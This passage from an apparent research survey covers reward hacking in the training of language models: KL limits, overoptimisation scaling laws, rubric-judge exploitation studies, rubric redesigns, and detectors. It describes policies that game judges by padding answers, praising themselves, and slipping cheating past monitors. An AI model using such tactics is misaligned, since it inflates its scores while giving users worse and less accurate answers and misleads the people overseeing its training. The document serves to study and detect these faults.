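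A KL limit does bound how much average quality can change. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the average can rise or fall by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. A KL divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1, while the bound at a divergence of 2 allows any change. A very tight limit therefore prevents a large fall in average quality whatever is wrong with the reward, but it also prevents large improvements.

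### Measuring the point where more training hurts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, compared 100,000 pairs of answers.
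2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.
3. They optimised language models against each small reward model, while the gold model measured how good the answers really were.

The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the law

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

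where $R$ is the gain over the starting model, $a$ is roughly how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ is how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The gain is highest where the slope $a - b - b\log d$ is zero, which happens at $\log d = 1.5$, or a KL divergence of $e^3$, about 20. The gain falls to zero at $\log d = a/b = 2.5$, a KL divergence of $e^5$, about 148. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before training. The peak is fairly flat, so stopping at any KL divergence between 5 and 50 keeps at least about 85 percent of the best possible gain.

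Under this law, the gain in quality falls to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance $d$ at which quality peaks, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks at step 1,000, it should therefore return to its starting level by about step 2,700.

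Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable policy might have found the reward model's flaws sooner. But the experiment compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

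Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The gain follows $d(a - bd)$, and the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. They fitted this law to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method can't be used to set a safe limit for the other.

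The observed decline in true quality fits the explanation by Kwa and colleagues that high scores come with errors that make answers worse. If the error were simple noise, normally distributed and unrelated to quality, selecting for a high score would still select partly for quality, so true quality would never fall. With equal variation in error and quality, half of every increase in the score would come from better quality.

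The gold model is a language model, and the small models had the same architecture. People might notice faults that the gold model misses, and their ratings would then peak earlier. Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem either, since researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

### How more comparisons move the limit

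Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data behind the reward model. A revised law from September 2026 adds one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as choosing good answers from a large collection whose true quality follows a normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain $\Delta$ is at most

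$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The formula limits the gain in two ways. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective, so the gain grows only with the square root of $K$. The comparisons also cover at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has no basis for choosing among the rest. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting point brings no more true gain and risks overoptimisation.

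If 1 percent of answers are relevant to a question, the second limit is 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 7.6 with 100,000. Ten times as much data therefore allows only about 2.3 more KL divergence, and raises the maximum possible gain from 3.3 to 3.9 standard deviations. With the older law, developers had to measure where quality peaked for each reward model. With the new one, they can estimate how to move the limit when the amount of data changes, although it does not describe how fast quality falls beyond the peak.

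To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of $M$. But $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. With larger reward models, the proposed formula fit significantly better than $\log M$.

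The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but no training. The theory also assumes that the comparisons follow true quality apart from random noise. If millions of comparisons came from a judge that prefers long answers, $M$ would be large and the formula would allow a large KL divergence, but the extra comparisons would only teach the reward model the judge's preference for length more precisely.

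### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest limit is to stop training early, as DeepSeek did by using its helpfulness reward for only 400 steps. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the policy stopped improving sooner. They trained with penalties of different strengths to test whether a penalty would steer the policy towards improvements that need little change. At a given KL divergence, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but no better gold score.

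They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it is still a serious problem for the idea that the penalty separates real improvements from gaming. If anything, the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty, so they left it out of their other experiments. The training algorithm's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

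As Gao and colleagues point out, some changes increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. Replacing "perhaps" with "possibly" in every answer would increase KL divergence considerably, but nobody would care. Claiming in one answer out of a hundred that a dangerous treatment is safe might increase it less.

Unlike stopping early, a penalty slows the policy down automatically, so a run left unattended is less likely to be ruined. But the developer still has to choose the penalty's strength, which is as difficult as choosing when to stop.

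### Ensembles and discounts for uncertainty

Other limits apply only where the reward looks unreliable. A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and trust a high score less when the models disagree. The developer might, for instance, use the lowest score as the reward, so that a trick that fools only one of five models doesn't raise it. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but the title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

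Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposed a smoother version in April 2026. It divides the estimated value $\mu$ of an action by a number that grows with disagreement:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among several value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among annotators, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement lowers the estimated value. Suppose a padded answer has an estimated value of 0.9 and a weighted disagreement of 0.3, while a plain one has 0.7 and 0.05. With $\lambda = 5$, the plain answer scores higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.36 for the padded one.

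Singha tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent could collect reward from a trap that its true objective penalised. The table gives visits to the trap in the smallest grid at the end of training.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty | 16.2 |
| Both kinds measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement among estimates | 4 |
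| Discount for both | 0 |

Measuring disagreement barely helped until the agent acted on it. The discount also had a drawback. The true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, a large improvement, but it was still negative, so the agent had learned to avoid the trap without doing well at the task.

The test was also easier than a real one. The annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic scores specifically to the trap, so their disagreement marked the place the agent was supposed to avoid. Singha also ran tests with simulated walking robots, but none with language models. Without human labels, a developer would have to use disagreement among several judges. If all the judges like long answers, they will agree on high scores for padded ones, and the discount won't lower the reward for padding.

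### Gates for secondary rewards

Many rewards combine a main goal with smaller ones, such as looking things up before judging. The policy may then pursue the smaller ones because they are easier. A gate prevents this by paying the secondary reward only when the policy has earned the main one. Hu and colleagues used one to train their judge with search tools:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{correct}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\mathrm{correct}} > 0]\cdot\lambda R_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

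The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the judge picked the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A correct verdict earns 1.5 if the judge chose its tools well and 1 if it didn't. A wrong verdict earns 0 however well the judge searched. If the program added the two rewards instead, a wrong verdict would still earn 0.5 for good searches.

When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the judge searched excessively in both training and testing. When they removed the tool reward, it answered without searching and its accuracy fell. Doubling the weight of the tool reward while keeping the gate made no significant difference. The gate therefore mattered more than the exact weight, which is useful because developers rarely know what weight to choose.

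This gate works because each training pair has a known right answer. An essay has no such answer, so a judge would have to decide whether the policy had earned the main reward. Yu and colleagues' rule works this way, setting the rubric reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. But a policy that learns to fool the judge on the essential criterion gets the main reward and all the secondary ones.

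### What a limit costs and where to set it

A limit also holds back real improvement. Under the law by Aouad and colleagues, a KL divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, even if the reward is perfect. A strict limit would probably have prevented much of what DeepSeek's reasoning model gained from thousands of training steps on problems with checkable answers. This is a good reason to match the limit to the quality of the reward.

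Setting the right limit is harder. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could find the peak in true quality only because they had a gold model to measure it. A developer training a policy to write essays has only the proxy score, which keeps rising after that peak. Under the law for reinforcement learning, a small error in estimating $b$ can put the limit far from the peak. If $b$ is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106.

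| Training stops at | True gain if $b = 0.4$ | True gain if $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| KL of 106 | 0.69 | 3.09 |

A developer who stops at 20 when the peak is at 106 loses about 20 percent of the possible gain, while one who continues to 106 when the peak is at 20 loses about 62 percent. A cautious limit can therefore work even when $b$ and the exact location of the peak are unknown, because it is better to stop too early than too late.

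This reply assumes that optimising the reward generally improves answers at first. In the wrong-dose example, the first update made a dangerous answer more probable. Stopping early would have reduced the damage but not produced a gain.

Developers could also do a trial run in which a strong model scores the outputs in place of people, as Gao and colleagues in effect did, and then stop the real run at the point where the trial scores peaked. The trial would be misleading if the strong model shared the proxy's biases. If both gave longer answers higher scores, the strong model's scores would keep rising after human readers had begun to find the answers worse, and the developers would stop too late. Occasional human ratings would correct this, but they would bring human judgement back into training. The alternative is to find another sign of gaming that appears early enough to stop the run in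 time.

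## Does a stronger judge or a better rubric stop the gaming?

Limiting optimisation doesn't remove the flaws in the reward. If the reward comes from a judge with a rubric, the developer can also try to fix those flaws, but first has to know whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. Suppose the rubric for the neck question awards points for telling the reader to see a doctor if an arm goes numb. If an answer says only that neck pain can be serious and the judge awards the points anyway, that is a mistake a better judge might avoid. But if an answer gives the warning, covers every other point in the rubric, and adds two pages of padding and an invented statistic, the judge would be right to give it full marks under this rubric, and only a better rubric would lower the score.

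In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured these two faults separately.

### A weak judge and a strong one

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using rubrics written by language models. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

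The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took no part in training. (OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both training judges, so the panel is not completely independent of them.) Every 25 steps, the panel graded answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics. From its verdicts, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

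Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

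A rising rate doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge more. Once a policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. The scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising, but the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, the same policy rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 percent and ended at 31.6.

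The weak judge did almost as well as a stronger one in an ordinary test of accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, which was as good as the panel members. Yet GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria during training. A developer who compared only their accuracy might have thought the cheaper judge was good enough. But the experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so this test didn't measure how reliable the panel is on the unusual answers that a policy learns to write.

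### How judges credit unmet criteria

Across the four runs, the training judges credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake and a smaller model sort the explanations into three groups. The examples in the table are for the neck question.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a compound criterion that is only half met | 36.0% | The criterion asks for warnings about a numb arm and a weak grip, and the answer mentions only the numb arm. |
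| Counting implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to "watch for changes", and the judge assumes that this includes numbness. |
| Matching the topic too loosely | 29.4% | The answer mentions nerves, and the judge credits a criterion about a trapped nerve. |

The proportions hardly changed during training, and they were similar for both judges and both subjects. The stronger judge therefore made the same kinds of mistake as the weaker one, but less often. Better instructions may not help much with half-met criteria, because the judges were already told to reject any criterion that the answer didn't fully meet. Splitting compound criteria into single points seems more promising. So does using an ordinary program to check criteria where possible, as Yu and colleagues did.

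### Biases that a policy can exploit

Some mistakes consistently favor one style of answer, and a policy can learn to write in that style. Length is the clearest case. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B, and science answers grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times, respectively. The rubrics were the same, so the weaker judge probably caused the extra growth, although Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once.

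Judges can also reward an answer for praising itself. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *AdvancedIF* (2025), which reports that models added long evaluations of their own answers and misled the judges checking them against rubrics. An answer about a sore neck might end by saying that it has covered all the important warning signs. If the judge counts implied content as stated, this sentence could earn points for several warnings that the answer never gives. *AdvancedIF* proposed criteria that penalise these self-evaluations.

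Flattery of the user is a likely problem, but there is less evidence about how much it raises the reward in training. Moonshot's rule against opening with praise suggests only that its staff thought a policy might learn to flatter.

Judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. The panel offers a rough test, because both training judges and one panel member, GPT-5.4, came from OpenAI. If the policy had mainly learned a style that OpenAI's models like, GPT-5.4 should have rated the trained model more favorably than the other two panel members did. But when the panel rated the medical answers without a rubric, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 0.94 points after training, compared with 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.39 for Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't rule out a preference for one's own style, but such a preference did not hide the decline and cannot explain why all three ratings fell.

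### Higher marks for worse answers

The lower ratings are the central result because they come from the medical run with the strong judge. On 500 test questions, the panel compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

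| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. About 90 percent of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, and less than 9 percent was on being correct or leaving something out. The share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, and a policy can attach a disclaimer to almost any answer. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead.

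The false claims seem to have come mainly from answers making more claims overall. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the proportion of false claims barely changed (−0.01). More false claims can still do more harm at the same error rate, as when one answer has six errors in 60 claims and another has two in 20.

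A stronger judge reduced this fault too. The overall rating of medical answers fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. For science answers, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the best of the four trained models won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its original version.

The panel rated answers without a rubric but still followed detailed instructions to count false claims, mark down padding, and rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors. A patient who wanted a thorough answer might choose differently, and no people compared the answers. The drop was also smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 57 percent of questions.

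*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline without relying on those instructions. A policy's rubric scores rose while its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria kept out of training. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of the loss, so padding was not the main cause.

### Finer criteria without duplicates

If the rubrics are at fault, developers could write better ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). RRD starts with eight sample answers to a question and a first list of criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, a language model breaks it into narrower ones. For example, "gives advice on posture" might become "says to hold the phone at eye level" and "suggests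 a break every half hour". A language model then removes overlapping criteria, and the process stops after 15 rejected proposals. This raises the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

More criteria help only if they measure different things. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers. In the simplest case, where $m$ criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, the limit is

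$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how informative each criterion is, $\sigma$ its noise, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The last fraction is in effect the number of independent criteria. If $\rho$ is 0, increasing $m$ from 7 to 20 nearly triples it. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the same increase only raises it from 1.75 to 1.90.

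RRD therefore also gives correlated criteria less weight. If two criteria about posture have a correlation of 0.8 and a third about painkillers is uncorrelated with both, the posture criteria get a weight of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. The weighting needs no human labels, because a program can estimate the correlations from how a judge scores unlabelled answers.

Not everyone agrees that overlap is a fault. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), several models write criteria in different roles, and a program removes only exact duplicates. If models in several roles independently include warning signs in their criteria, the warning signs may be important, and merging the criteria would reduce the influence of those signs on the reward.

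RRD improved judging. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric, 42.9 percent with rubrics written from the question alone, and 73.3 percent with RRD. Training with RRD also raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a collection of general tasks, from 77.9 to 82.8 percent, while training with ordinary rubrics raised it to 79.2 percent.

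None of this tests whether RRD prevents reward hacking. BiGGen Bench and HealthBench, which Shen and colleagues also used, both grade answers against criteria, so a policy could raise its scores by covering more points in a bloated answer. Shen and colleagues report that the training reward rose by up to 160 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for other rubrics. This is weak evidence of quality because the training reward also rose in the runs where the answers got worse. Finer criteria probably also start from a lower score, which makes the same gain a larger percentage increase.

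RRD might reduce the judge's mistakes, because a narrow criterion is harder to only partly meet. But it could make padding worse by giving the policy more points to mention. One of its filters adds to that risk by deleting any criterion that favors answers from the weaker Llama3-8B over those from GPT-4o. If the weaker model's answers were shorter, the filter could delete a criterion that rewards brevity. Shen and colleagues advise against using the filter where people may prefer caution or brevity.

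### Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric mainly has to rank the best answers correctly. As training proceeds, the policy writes mostly answers with high scores, so mistakes among poor answers soon stop mattering. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the average true quality of the best policy's answers is

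$$Q = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers that score $u$, also ranked from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, answers in the top tenth by score get 63 percent of the policy's probability, and the whole bottom half gets less than 1 percent. A perfect judge leads to an average quality of 0.90. A judge that ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order does just as well, but one that reverses the better half brings the average down to 0.60.

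This calculation assumes that equally good answers always get the same score. It therefore doesn't cover a judge that scores a padded answer above an equally good plain one, and padding is one of the main ways to game a rubric.

To improve the ranking of the best answers, GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers to a question and adds or changes criteria to separate them. It then rescores all the sample answers and repeats this with the new top two. In one medical example, two strong answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that rewarded saying urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

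Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with these rubrics and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The trained model won 21.7 percent of comparisons on health questions with the first rubrics, and 34.4 percent with rubrics refined on four pairs of varied, excellent answers.

They also tested for overoptimisation by training for much longer. With the first rubrics, or rubrics refined on only one pair, win rates and benchmark scores in health and finance peaked early and then fell quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed both declines until late in training but did not prevent them.

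The refined rubrics were still poor at ranking good answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9 percent of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3 percent, with ties counted as mistakes. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the comparisons could miss any fault it overlooks. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that a decline could not come from two models having different preferences. But the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria during training, and the experiment does not show whether the late decline came from its mistakes or from gaps in the rubrics.

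### Penalties for padding and errors

Refining a rubric can add more things for an answer to mention, as the imaging criterion does. Negative criteria seem to address padding more directly, but they have helped less than expected. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score with and without pitfalls written by a model. A criterion against invented statistics doesn't penalize invented case histories, and in a weighted sum, a policy can offset a penalty by earning points on other criteria.

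Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, therefore score every sentence instead of trying to list every fault. Their FORK reward combines coverage $C$, the usual weighted share of criteria met, with precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. With equal weight on each, the reward is

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

Suppose a long answer about a sore neck covers 80 percent of the rubric, but only 8 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct. A shorter answer covers 70 percent, and 6 of its 8 sentences are necessary and correct. A normal rubric reward gives the long answer 0.8 and the short one 0.7, while FORK gives them 0.53 and 0.72.

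A judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the criteria. Each criterion is worth one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences say to take breaks, each gets a third of a point. A sentence counts as necessary only if its total credit is high enough.

Ryu and colleagues tested this with the same model, question collection and rubric-free judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues. On medical questions, the model trained with the normal reward won only 10.6 percent of comparisons with its original version. The model trained with FORK won 68.0 percent, with similar coverage and answers less than half as long. FORK was also more precise than the simpler remedies of adding general criteria for necessity and correctness or giving existing negative criteria more weight.

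This is the strongest evidence that a different reward can correct the fault in the rubrics. It is partly circular, because FORK rewards concision and correctness, which the comparison instructions also favor. But the trained model still beat the original when Ryu and colleagues changed the instructions.

FORK also makes omissions from the rubric more harmful. If the rubric has no criterion about numb arms, the normal reward would ignore a sentence warning about them, whereas FORK would count it as unnecessary and lower the score. A policy could also game the sentence count by packing several points into one long sentence.

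*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the criteria but groups them. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a specified failure. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In the wrong-dose example, grouping the dose with its explanation would deny the long answer credit for explaining the wrong amount, but the short, correct answer would also get no credit from that group.

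*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that a policy cannot rely on one template that satisfies them all. It measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a separate measure of quality. But the method cannot add criteria that the rubric is missing.

### What would settle the dispute

The experiments so far change either the judge or the rubric, and language models make most of the final comparisons. A better test would train the same policy with every combination of a weak or strong judge and an ordinary or improved rubric. Each combination would need several runs that continue well past the point where answers usually start to get worse. Doctors would then compare the resulting answers with the original model's, without knowing which was which and without instructions about length, and others would check the facts. These human judgements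 would not feed into the reward.

If doctors' preference for the trained model kept growing with a strong judge and an improved rubric, those remedies would have stopped the gaming on that task. If their preference rose and then fell, the remedies would only have delayed the gaming. If doctors preferred the trained model even with ordinary rubrics, the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found would mostly reflect the instructions they gave the panel.

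The doctors should also describe, in their own words, any faults they notice. For instance, a policy might learn to write short, accurate answers that sound far too certain, which a test that counted only errors and padding would miss. If faults like this became more common as the measured ones declined, the improved rubric would only have made the gaming harder to see.

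## Can gaming be detected without human labels, and what follows if it is missed?

Having doctors monitor a whole training run would be too slow and expensive, and the reward alone doesn't show whether the policy is gaming it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect gaming by comparing the reward with a measure the policy isn't trained to increase.

### A panel of outside judges

One way to detect gaming is to have a panel of models not used in training grade the same answers, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak judge's scores were inflated. They flagged a criterion only when all three panel models rejected it. This prevents one unusual verdict from raising a false alarm, but it also misses any mistake by the training judge that even one panel model shares.

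The panel is expensive to run. In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics averaged 26 criteria, so each check on 300 questions takes about 23,000 verdicts from some of the most expensive models available.

Using models from several developers helps only if those models make different mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found evidence that they may not. In a programming task, a policy learned to get its cheating past one judge. Three judges from other developers, which the policy had never trained against, then became worse at recognising the cheating too. Their accuracy fell by about three quarters as much as that of the original judge. (Stronger judges or better instructions might have held up better.)

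A panel is most informative when it disagrees with the training judge. It must also grade without the rubric to detect what the rubric leaves out.

### How much of the rubric the policy has learned

Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no outside model, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can read the rubric:

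1. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions.
2. A program computes the probability that the policy gives to each of these answers with the rubric, and again without it.
3. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(o_i \mid x_i) - \ell(o_i \mid x_i, C_i)\Big]$$

Here $o_i$ is an answer, $x_i$ is the question, $C_i$ is the rubric, $n$ is the number of answers, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable with the rubric they were written for.

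Suppose an answer about the sore neck has an average log-probability per token of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so each token is on average about three quarters as probable without the rubric. If training teaches the policy to mention warning signs even when it isn't given the rubric, the gap might shrink to −0.1. But if the policy learns vague phrases that the judge wrongly counts as warning signs, the answers it writes without the rubric don't become more like those it writes with it, and the gap stops shrinking.

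This happened in both runs with the weak judge. The gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then levelled off or widened again. Each time, the turning point was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, which came at about step 250 in the medical run, but the training reward was highest at or just before the end. Across all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. The warning would come a little after the turning point, because nobody can recognise a peak until the next few measurements are lower.

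Each check requires 3,000 answers, but it needs no judgments from other models and, unlike the Model Collapse Step, no true answers. Its main weakness is that it measures progress towards the rubric, whatever the rubric rewards. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have let those runs continue, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

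### Planting a bias in the judge

It is hard to test whether a check gives its warning in time, because nobody knows exactly when gaming begins in an ordinary run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training setup with a known flaw. The reward is

$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

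where $J_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. Gaming begins when the two scores move apart and the feature becomes common among high-scoring answers.

Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time, while training Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

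| Feature that earned the bonus | Training data | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. It is 1 if the feature was equally common in both, and below 1 if it was rarer in successful answers. Features with a low ratio took much longer to spread, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including an incidental warm closing phrase, and so reinforces a feature less if it appears mostly in unsuccessful answers.

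Because of this delay, a 400-step test of the judge would not have shown that self-praise could raise its scores. Once gaming began, though, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing even when asked.

The gaming also hurt performance on HealthBench, where the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with the clean judge but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A general test can miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same habits.

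### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used the six runs to test a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing a training log. The agent is given the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible trick, counts how often the trick occurs at different training steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

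The best version of the monitor misjudged when gaming began by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the three-part format, which spread gradually and had no clear starting point. Checking each run cost about five cents. Two simpler monitors, which examined samples from each step separately, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, so the trick is visible only when steps are compared. Hardly any answers end that way at step 50, but most do at step 150.

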